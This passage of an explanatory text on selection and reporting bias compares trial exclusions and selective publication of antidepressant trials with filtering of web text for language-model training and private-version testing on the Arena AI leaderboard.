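Nüesch and colleagues estimated that a difference of 0.13 standard deviations is a quarter to a half of the usual benefit from an arthritis treatment. Chance could explain this average difference, since its confidence interval includes zero. The difference also varied widely across the 14 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many trials) that the trials came from. In four of them, the trials with exclusions showed significantly larger benefits, and in one they showed significantly smaller ones. When Nüesch and colleagues kept only trials that had analysed everyone, six of the 14 pooled results stopped being statistically significant. But those results were then based on fewer patients, and the trials with exclusions were also older and less carefully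 run in other respects.

Abraha, Cherubini and colleagues (2015), in *Deviation from intention to treat analysis in randomised trials*, found a clearer difference. They sorted trials by whether the researchers described a standard intention-to-treat analysis, a modified one, or neither. A modified analysis might count only patients who took at least one dose. Modified trials showed larger treatment benefits than standard trials, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.83. An odds ratio below 1 means that the treatment helped, so where standard trials gave an odds ratio of 0.80, modified trials typically gave about 0.66.

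This probably overstates the effect of the exclusions. Half of the "standard" trials also left patients out, and companies were more likely to have paid for the modified ones. Abraha and colleagues adjusted for exclusions, funding and several other features of the trials, and the ratio moved slightly further from 1, to 0.80. If exclusions were the whole cause, adjusting for them should have shrunk the gap. Trials described as "modified" seem to differ from the others in some further way.

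In *Impact of per-protocol analysis on treatment effects in randomised controlled trials*, Mostazir, Taylor and colleagues avoided comparing unlike trials by comparing the results of both kinds of analysis within each trial. They used trials published in leading medical journals between 2017 and 2019 whose researchers had reported both. The average gap was a reassuringly small 2%, but it widened by about another 2% for every additional 10% of the treatment group who had departed from the protocol, and in one trial 77% had done so. These trials are probably better than most, however, because their researchers published both results.

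The review *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that missing patients were associated with exaggerated benefits in some comparisons between trials and understated benefits in others. So a reader who knows only that a trial left people out cannot correct its result by a standard amount.

The share of patients missing is also a poor guide to bias. Schulz and Grimes describe a rule of thumb that losing track of fewer than 5% of patients probably causes little bias, while losing more than 20% may be serious. They caution that the rule can mislead when the outcome is rare. The Anturane trial excluded 4% of its patients, which is below the 5% threshold, but those patients accounted for 14 of the 163 deaths, or 9%. Excluding ten deaths from one group and four from the other mattered because the result depended on a gap of only 15 deaths.

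### What the reporting rules require

Many medical journals ask researchers to follow CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, last updated in 2025. EQUATOR Network's *Definition of who is included in each analysis*, part of the CONSORT guidance, recommends stating exactly which patients each analysis includes, and in which group. It advises against the terms "modified intention-to-treat" and "per protocol" because researchers use them to mean different things. If an analysis leaves out people who got too little treatment, the report should say how much treatment was enough to be included.

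The companion page, EQUATOR Network's *Losses and exclusions*, requires researchers to report how many patients in each group were lost or excluded after random assignment, and why. "Protocol deviation" is not a sufficient reason. Researchers must say what the deviation was and why it led them to exclude the patient. The trial's flow diagram, which tracks everyone from random assignment to analysis, should include patients who turned out to be ineligible.

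These rules would have required the Anturane investigators to print something like the table of 71 patients in their first report, but would not have stopped them from leaving those patients out of the analysis. The guidance recommends intention-to-treat analysis but accepts that strict adherence is often impossible, because researchers cannot count an outcome they never observed, and filling in a guess can introduce its own bias. One passage it reprints as an example of good reporting describes a "modified intention-to-treat" analysis that dropped patients found to be ineligible after random assignment.

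## Exclusion by automatic filter: web text for language models

The Anturane investigators judged 71 patients one at a time. A language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in a vast body of text, and a company that trains one has to decide which of hundreds of millions of web pages to keep. It therefore uses automatic filters, and nobody reads most of the pages they delete.

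### From web page to training text

Most public collections of training text start from web pages saved by Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has collected them since 2008 using a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically. Google researchers made one of the best-known collections, C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), from the April 2019 snapshot.

C4's language detector kept only pages it rated at least 99% likely to be in English. Other filters deleted lines with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation, which got rid of menus and buttons. They also deleted repeated text, pages with fewer than five sentences, and any page containing a word on a blocklist of obscene and offensive words. Makers of later collections often use programs called classifiers to score each page for toxicity or quality, and delete pages on the wrong side of a cut-off.

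Each step can delete more from some groups or subjects than from others. A language detector may mistake a dialect for a foreign language. Rules about sentences remove pages by shops and photographers, who write little running text. Removing duplicates loses little information but reduces the weight of anything that many sites copy. A blocklist that contains "sex" removes sex education as well as pornography, and a quality score depends on which texts its designers picked as examples of good writing. These filters test every page in the same way, unlike the one-sided rule in the reserpine example, but pages from different groups pass at different rates.

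Small differences between groups compound when one filter follows another. If three independent filters each keep 90% of one group's pages and 80% of another's, 73% of the first group's pages remain and 51% of the second's.

### What the C4 blocklist removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), one of the first detailed audits of such a collection, compares three versions of C4.

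| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens (words and punctuation marks) |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in English, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents that had passed the other tests but 21% of their text, because the deleted documents were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. One listed word is enough to delete a whole document, and a long document is more likely to contain one.

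The list was written to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the documents it removed from C4 into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 deleted documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. The sample is small, and the percentages imply that most of these deletions were ones the filter was meant to make.

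The most widely known result is that the blocklist deleted 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest.

### How far to trust the dialect figures

Nobody knows who wrote most web pages, so Dodge and colleagues used a classifier that Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016. The classifier learned which words were typical of which population from 60 million tweets with locations, combined with census figures on race and ethnicity. It gives any text a probability for each of four dialect categories, and Dodge and colleagues labelled each document with the most likely category. The label therefore describes how closely a document's vocabulary resembles certain tweets and does not identify who wrote the document.

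Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same classifier to look for African American Language, their name for the dialect, in 12 collections of training text. To check its labels, three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts it had picked out of C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the classifier had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. With a sound classifier, the share would rise with the probability. Many of the mistaken texts were lists of search terms or of rappers' names. The readers thought 51% of the C4 texts that did contain features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be by a person, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

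The 42% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much African American writing the blocklist removed. The counts in *Data Caricatures* imply a similar loss, 37%, but they come from the same classifier and have the same errors.

It is easier to believe that the blocklist removed more of this dialect than of others. Dodge and colleagues point out that the list includes a racial slur that many Black speakers use among themselves without much offence. Deas and colleagues also ran a program that looks for 17 grammatical constructions, such as "he be driving", which do not depend on rappers' names. All 17 were less common after the blocklist was applied than before.

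The dialect was already rare in the text that became C4 before the blocklist was applied, because of what people put on the web, what Common Crawl collected and what the other filters deleted. Without the blocklist, about one document in 900 would have carried the label, compared with about one in 1,300 with it. Both shares are far below the African American share of the US population, about an eighth, though not all African Americans use the dialect.

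### Quality scores and language detectors

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, used what website owners write about themselves instead of guessing at their backgrounds. They collected 10.3 million sites with an "about" page, extracted the owner's subject, occupation and location where the page gave them, and took one other page from each site. They then ran ten filters that developers had used for language models.

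Several of these were quality classifiers, which score a page by its resemblance to reference texts such as Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. One copied the filter behind OpenAI's GPT-3. When Lucy and colleagues used it to delete the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, they lost 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. When they kept only the top tenth, 38% of news correspondents' pages remained. A developer may be happy to lose home inspectors' advertisements, but a filter of this kind selects pages partly by subject, not only by how well they are written.

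The evidence that such filters favour privileged people is mixed. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower, but the relationship was weak, and a country's scores were not significantly related to its economic output. Nearly all the filters removed more of organisations' pages than of individuals', although Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to do better because they can afford editors. They cite a 2022 study of American high-school newspapers, in which a GPT-3-style filter was more likely to rate text from wealthier, more educated and urban areas as high quality.

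One of the language detectors was 2.4 times as likely to delete a page from East Asia as a page from northern Europe. Differences in subject explain part of this gap, because many East Asian sites list products, but pages from Asia had the lowest scores even after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for subject and length. The detectors misclassified English that contained unfamiliar names and gave low scores to pages that repeated the same content in two languages. The true gap is probably larger, because the study included only pages that another detector had already classified as probably English.

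Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 gave lower scores to African American Language than to white mainstream English. But they used only texts to which the tweet-based classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8. In C4, their readers had confirmed African American Language in less than a third of such texts. If the test sample was similar, the filters may have been giving low scores to lists of search terms, which developers would want to delete.

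A developer can reduce such losses by checking what a filter would remove. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch collection whose curators read examples close to each cut-off and set the cut-offs separately for different sources. They did this partly because the language filter could score dialects as less Dutch and so be more likely to delete them.

### Filters for harmful text

Filters aimed at abuse and pornography remove much less text than quality filters do. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl from 2024. They found the named people in each sample, looked up their sex and origin in the database Wikidata, and counted how many mentions each filter deleted. They conclude that harm filters worsen the under-representation of women. The results below, for four of the filters, add together their figures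 for Western people and people of post-colonial origin.

| Filter | Mentions of men deleted | Mentions of women deleted | Women's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 21.5% |
| C4's blocklist | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Quality: similar to Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Quality: similar to pages linked from Reddit | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

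The harm filters deleted text about women at two to three times the rate of text about men, but they deleted so little that women's share hardly changed. The quality filters had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Some of the harm filters' deletions were also intended, since the Western women they removed most often were pornographic actors.

Stranisci and Hardmeier's other main finding is more useful to developers, because it shows that deleting low-quality text is a poor way to remove abuse. The Reddit-based quality filter deleted about 45% of sentences but kept 69% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged.

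A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), makes stronger claims. It examined four filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, C4's blocklist flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. For women and men the figures were 61% and 47%. These rates cannot show how often text about a group disappears, because they leave out the sentences that no filter flagged. If the filters flagged one in a hundred sentences about transgender people, and the blocklist flagged nearly all of those, its rate would be close to 100% even though 99% of the sentences had passed every filter.

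Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters flagged, including one about how doctors examine warts. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the share of mistakes among all flagged text is probably lower.

The four filters also let through some sentences that Llama Guard, a guardrail made by Meta, flagged. A third of those flags concerned privacy, which is expected because the filters weren't designed to find private data. Developers who want to remove names, addresses and other personal details need a separate step.

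### Sites that refuse crawlers

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by using a file called robots.txt, a convention from the 1990s. The file can address all crawlers or particular ones, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. It has no legal force of its own, and several AI companies have been accused of ignoring it. An owner's refusal resembles declining a survey invitation, but it changes the data only if the developer obeys.

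*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked the robots.txt files of 14,000 sites whose text appears in C4 and two similar collections. In mid-2023, about 1% of the collections' text came from sites that completely barred at least one crawler belonging to an AI company or a web archive. By April 2024, the share was between 5% and 7%. For the roughly 4,000 sites that supplied the most text, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and for the news sites among them from 3% to nearly 45%. No single company lost access to that much text, because site owners did not bar every crawler. In C4's largest sites, owners barred OpenAI from 26% of the text but Meta from only 4%.

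*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer who obeys these files and makes no other adjustment will therefore collect a higher proportion of misinformation than one who ignores them.

Ordinary sites opt out of AI training much less often, and many of the opt-outs were not chosen by the sites' owners. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five central European countries in October 2026. The share that opted out ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. Among the Czech sites, 78% of the opt-outs were default settings written by a web platform or hosting company. Where a provider made opting out the default, 60% to 95% of its sites had an opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had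 to switch it on.

Lawenda also found that the usual way of counting opt-outs misses many of them. It uses lists of sites from Common Crawl, which cannot collect pages from sites that bar its crawler. As with the vaccination surveys, the missing cases could be found only by checking an outside source. A random sample of 10,000 addresses from Slovakia's official register showed that the Common Crawl list had missed about a third of the country's opt-outs.

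### What filtering does to the models

These audits describe only the data. A group's text can become rarer without a model getting noticeably worse at handling it, and the only way to find out whether the model gets worse is to train models on different versions of the data and compare them.

Such experiments support the basic case for filtering. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained the same small model separately on C4 and on three versions of it that a toxicity classifier had filtered with increasing strictness. Each model then continued the openings of toxic passages, 25 times each. The model trained on C4 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the openings. The figure was 63% with the mildest filter, which kept 85% of the documents, and 41% with the strictest, which kept 22%. The same classifier both filtered the data and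 scored the results, which makes the method look better, but human readers also found the filtered models less toxic.

Methods that reduced toxicity also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially text about marginalised groups or in their dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found a similar loss for African American English in models detoxified after their main training. It traced the problem to the data used to train toxicity classifiers, in which the dialect and mentions of minorities appeared too often among the toxic examples. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite an experiment in which models trained without toxic text became worse at recognising it.

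Filtering by language can do similar harm in models that handle pictures. According to *FineVision* (2025), a paper on a dataset of images and text, Pouget and colleagues showed in 2024 that keeping only pictures with English captions raised models' scores on the usual tests, which centre on Western countries. But the models knew less about other cultures and did worse for poorer groups.

Obeying opt-outs seems to have done little harm to models so far. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without the sites that had refused crawlers by January 2025, and found almost no difference in general knowledge. Leaving out major publishers did hurt performance in specialised fields such as biomedical research. For *Apertus* (2025), an open model for many languages, developers also removed pages that crawlers had saved before the sites refused them. This removed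 more text in English than in other languages.

Deleting a group's text doesn't always harm that group. Lucy and colleagues note that some writers would rather not have companies train on their work. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, so a model may need to understand a dialect without writing it.

The experiments on toxicity and opt-outs used models with about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. The detailed tests of losses for particular groups date from 2021. Outsiders can't easily repeat this work on commercial models, because companies seldom publish their training text or filters. Of the 55 technical reports that Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed, the older ones more often came with filters that other researchers could run. In the report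 on its Gemma models, Google said only that it had used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content.

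## Reporting bias in published results: antidepressant trials and an AI leaderboard

Drug companies in the United States can hide less than AI companies can. A company that wants to sell a new drug must give the FDA its trial results, including the disappointing ones, so researchers can compare the FDA's files with the results published in journals.

### Seventy-four trials in the FDA's files

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, made this comparison for 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support an application, and the protocol must name the main outcome and the method of analysis in advance. The company then reports the results by that method and submits the raw data, which the FDA's own statisticians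 reanalyse. A company therefore can't drop a trial that went badly, or present a lucky secondary result as the main one. The FDA's files serve as a complete list of the trials behind an approval, but they don't cover trials that companies run afterwards.

Turner and colleagues found 74 trials in the files, with 12,564 patients in total, that compared one of the drugs with a placebo as a short-term treatment for depression. They looked for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they couldn't find one. The FDA had judged each trial positive, negative or questionable. A typical questionable trial had positive results on several secondary outcomes but not on its main one.

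| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) presented as positive, but the FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. In the 11 trials that journals presented as positive but the FDA did not, the main result was not statistically significant. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one.

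The drugs also looked stronger in the journals. Turner and colleagues measured effect size as the difference between the drug group's and the placebo group's average improvement, divided by the standard deviation of the patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the journals overstated it by 32%. The journals' figure was higher for all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%.

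Leaving out unpublished trials accounts for a little more than half of that gap. By the FDA's figures, the average effect was 0.37 in the published trials and 0.15 in the unpublished ones, so omitting the latter raises the overall average from 0.31 to 0.37. The remaining rise, to 0.41, comes from articles that gave a better result than the FDA had for the same trial.

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or editors had turned them down. They argued that even if some trials were too flawed to publish, the companies owed the patients a public reason for not publishing, because they were well funded and had run the trials to international guidelines. They also stressed that each of the 12 drugs beat placebo when they pooled its trials.

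Their count left out pooled articles, which cover several trials at once, so some of the 23 missing trials had appeared in print. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, counts 32 without an article of their own, of which only nine had never appeared anywhere. The other 23 appeared only in pooled articles, which gave the trial's own result on its original question for only 22% of them. One duloxetine trial appeared in 44 pooled articles and another in 36. Of all the pooled articles, 5% had a negative conclusion, always about safety.

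### The significance filter

Journals that print only statistically significant results distort the record in the same way as the invented town's clinics, which published only high counts of back pain.

Suppose a drug has a true effect of 0.20, and many teams test it in trials with a standard error of 0.10, which takes about 400 patients each. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error, so most of the trials will find something between 0 and 0.40. To be statistically significant, a result must be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, or 0.196. About 52% of the trials will pass. The average of those that pass is

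published average = true effect + standard error × (height of the bell curve at the cut-off / area of the curve above it)

which here is 0.20 + 0.10 × (0.399 / 0.516), or about 0.28. The trials that fail average 0.12. Everyone who did a trial was honest and competent, and the published effect is still 40% too large.

The size of the error depends on the size of the trials.

| True effect | Patients per trial | Trials that pass | Published average |
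|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 160 | 24% | 0.41 |
| 0.20 | 400 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 1,600 | 98% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 400 | 2.5% | 0.23 |

Almost every result from a large trial passes the filter, so the filter adds little bias there, but small trials pass only when chance inflates their results. The last row shows that a useless drug would look slightly better than a drug with a real effect of 0.20 if researchers published only its few lucky trials.

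The older antidepressant trials were small, with a median of about 150 patients. If each had had 160 patients and the true effect had been 0.31, 49% would have been positive, and publishing only those would have raised the published average effect to 0.44. In fact, 51% were positive and the published average was 0.41. Trials of this size will fail to reach significance about half the time when the true effect is modest, so the high number of failed trials doesn't mean that the drugs were useless.

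### The file drawer and the funnel plot

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal, one of Turner's co-authors, had named this the file drawer problem in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts the worst case Rosenthal imagined, in which journals publish only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% stay in researchers' file drawers.

Rosenthal also proposed a way to judge how serious the problem might be, which is to calculate how many unseen studies with an average effect of zero would make the combined result no longer significant. If the number is implausibly large, the effect is probably real. For ten published trials from the 400-patient example, the number is about 270, although only about nine trials would actually be unpublished. The test correctly indicates that the drug works, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect, which the ten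 trials overstate by 40%. It would have been equally reassuring about antidepressants. The test also assumes that the hidden studies average zero, but when unfavourable results are the ones hidden, the hidden studies of a useless drug will average below zero.

A funnel plot, another common check, graphs each trial's effect against its precision. Large trials should cluster near the true value and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides, forming a funnel. A gap where the small, unfavourable trials should be suggests that somebody has withheld them. This check missed the bias in the antidepressant trials. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* shows funnel plots of each drug's published trials, and none looks lopsided, even though the journals overstated all 12 drugs' effects. One reason may be that the hidden trials weren't especially small,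 with a median of 146 patients compared with 153 for the published ones. There were also only about four published trials per drug, too few for a gap to stand out.

Other methods try to correct for selective publication. An analyst who assumes that journals print only significant results can work backwards from a published average effect of 0.28, in trials that each have a standard error of 0.10, to a true effect of 0.20. That estimate would be wrong if journals also printed some nonsignificant trials, or if writers swapped one outcome for another, as in the 11 recast articles. Turner and colleagues judged in 2008 that no existing test could reliably detect reporting bias or rule it out.

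### Trial registration

The alternative is to list trials before anyone knows their results. The US government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 a committee of leading medical editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance, and the following year registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and added a database of results.

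*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The 30 trials included 13,747 patients, and the FDA judged 15 of the trials positive.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Negative or questionable trials that journals reported openly | 11% | 47% |
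| Average effect, FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect, journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Overstatement | 32% | about 21% |

(The 11% is 4 trials of 37. The 2008 study had counted 3 of 36.)

Of the eight negative trials of newer drugs that journals did not report openly, six were never published. The other two appeared only in a joint article, which did not use the planned method for handling dropouts and found a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the planned method, the effect was 0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.28.

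The improvement is real but hard to credit to registration alone. Turner and colleagues note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have changed companies' behaviour anyway. The newer trials were also about three times as large, and selective reporting distorts the results of large trials less, so some of the fall in overstatement may have nothing to do with greater openness. The size of the fall is also uncertain. When they counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the overstatement disappeared, though they think this is because those were the doses that had done well.

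Their list of trials offers more direct evidence. Eight of the 15 negative trials have a registry number, and all eight were published, six of them openly reported as negative. Only one of the seven trials without a registry number was published. This is what one would expect if registration made trials harder to leave unpublished. But five of those seven were trials of one drug, vilazodone, so one company's decisions could explain most of the difference.

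Enforcement has been weak. By 2022 the US government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines from companies and universities that hadn't posted results, and many journals still published trials that nobody had registered in time. Registration also leaves the decision to publish until after the results are known. Under a newer scheme called Registered Reports, a journal reviews the question and method and decides whether to accept the article before the study begins, so the results can't influence its decision. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, but few major medical journals did.

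### Private versions on an AI leaderboard

AI developers also choose which test results to show. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, opened in 2023 and is one of the best-known rankings of language models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, allowing for the strength of its opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time.

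Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected records of the site's contests between January and March 2025 and looked for models entered under code names. They found 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Including the separate ranking for models that handle images, Meta had 43. Only a version the company went on to release would get a public score. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller competitor on the same leaderboard, and say their own experience with it prompted the study.

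If 27 versions were equally good, the best score would still be about two standard errors above their average. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the top version would gain about 13 points by luck. A company that submitted one version would gain nothing on average.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

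### The operators' reply

Arena disputed much of this. It said the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and so did not really differ. That is true, and a gap of 17 points is ordinary chance error for scores with margins of about 20 points. But a company that can publish the higher of two such scores benefits from this kind of error.

Arena had a better case on the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues had simulated the gain from choosing the best version, reporting about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen. Arena's own simulation, with identical versions and 3,000 votes each, gave a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50, close to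 the 13 points calculated above for 27.

The note also separates luck from real differences between versions, and says that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. Luck explains less of the best version's lead when the versions truly differ more. If the true scores of 27 versions had a standard deviation of 20 points, for example, the best would score about 42 points above the average, and only 3 or 4 of those points would be luck.

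However, a version can be truly better at winning votes without being better at anything else. Meta had adjusted its listed Llama 4 entry to please human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. According to The Decoder, the ordinary version did much worse when it was added to the ranking.

Arena's other main argument was that the bias fades, because people keep voting after a model's release and the company can't choose among those votes. If the early votes stay in the total, a 13-point gain from luck shrinks to about 6 points after another 3,000 votes and to about 3 after 9,000. This is a better safeguard than the antidepressant trials had, since new data don't change a published journal article. But the announcement and the headlines come at the release, when the bias is largest.

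Arena also denied having a secret policy, and said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and open to every company. But in the same reply it promised that a future policy would say explicitly that companies may test several versions. Smaller developers could have read the old rules without realising this was allowed.

### Fixed tests

Many AI rankings use a fixed set of questions instead of votes, and there the top score can be too high even if nobody hides anything. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, call this the winner's curse. A model that comes first among many close rivals usually got there through luck with the questions as well as ability. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two models tied for first place among 173 each solved 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score was 0.9 percentage points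 too high. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this estimated excess. Across 14 rankings, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

Their correction repeatedly draws random subsets of the tasks, ranks the models on each, and measures how far the winner's score on the subset exceeds its score on the full set. In a test that ranked the models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half, the correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. This is possible because the leaderboard includes the losing models' scores, whereas the published antidepressant results left out many unfavourable trials. The correction cannot account for model versions that never appeared on the leaderboard.

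Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, adapt Rosenthal's question to those versions. They ask how many private attempts it would take before a published lead stopped being good evidence that the company had a better model than its rival. The number is higher when the attempts are alike. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so testing many of them gives fewer separate chances of a lucky high score. Across a range of plausible cases, 27 related versions were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones.

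They applied this method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, an older ranking of freely downloadable models. Of 394 leads that a model held over the one just below it, only three were statistically significant, even if nobody had hidden anything. One was the top model's lead. On one assumption about how alike its hidden rivals were, that lead would stay significant with at most 8 to 17 of them, depending on the method of calculation, but not with 27. The 27 comes from Arena, and nobody knows how many versions the companies on this leaderboard had tried. Like Rosenthal's number, the method measures how fragile a result is but doesn't show whether anyone hid something.

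### What Arena has changed

Under Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, any company may test several versions of a model before a release. A privately tested model gets a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. This rule is broader than Arena's 2025 promise, which applied only when a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. However, the promise specified 2,000 new votes, and the current rules give no number. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired. Once Arena starts testing a publicly available model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena will publish the score whatever it is.

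Arena has no such rule for unreleased models, so a company can see its model's result privately and withdraw the model. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to a set number of versions at a time, such as three. Arena has not adopted either proposal.

A company may reasonably want some privacy, so that rivals don't learn about a model it is still developing. But Arena could publish the number of versions behind each listed score without naming any of them, and Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask for this number. Arena also has a financial interest in keeping the companies content. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached annualised revenue of $100 million by June 2026.

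Arena holds the results of its private tests, much as the FDA held the results of the unpublished antidepressant trials. Turner et al. could read the FDA's older reviews because colleagues had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. That act does not apply to Arena, which is a private company.

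## Reporting bias in what people write down: causes of death and everyday facts

Antidepressant makers chose not to publish unfavourable results, but far more information is missing from written records because nobody thought it worth writing down. Newspapers report murders but seldom report that an 84-year-old has died of heart failure, and hardly anyone writes that they breathed this morning. A person or program that treats text as a record of the world will therefore overestimate how common murder is relative to everyday events such as breathing.

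### From event to dataset

People mostly write about what is notable. Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from that period in its knowledge base were famous. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), use this example to warn researchers who extract facts from text.

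What people write down must then be digitized. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that even Google's enormous collection of scanned books contains little more than 6% of all the books ever published.

Data collectors take what is easiest to get, which is mostly recent, online and in English. According to *Fantastic Biases (What are They) and Where to Find Them* (Barriere, 2024), the training text for GPT-3 had 50 times as much English as French, the next most common language. English speakers outnumber French speakers by far less than 50 to 1.

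Finally, copying multiplies whatever people have written down. Gordon and Van Durme suggest counting only distinct references, and mention the film *True Lies*. A program that counts every repetition of the title could take it as strong evidence about lies.

In a hypothetical region, heart disease kills 1,000 people in a year and murder kills 10. Local papers report 20 of the heart disease deaths and 9 of the murders.

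| Stage | Heart deaths | Murders | Murders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Articles in local papers | 20 | 9 | 31% |
| Articles that go online | 15 | 9 | 38% |
| Articles that the collector finds | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| The same articles with copies on other sites | 10 | 40 | 80% |

The number of murders per heart death rises from 0.01 in actual deaths to 4 in the collected text, a factor of 400. Reporters' choices multiply the ratio by 45, copying multiplies it by 5, and the two stages in between multiply it by about 1.3 each. Deleting the duplicates reduces murder's share of the two causes only to 44%.

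### Deaths and articles in 2023

In *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), Our World in Data, a statistics website linked to the University of Oxford, compared what killed Americans in 2023 with the causes of death that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website wrote about. The comparison covered the 12 leading causes of death plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, which together accounted for 76% of all deaths.

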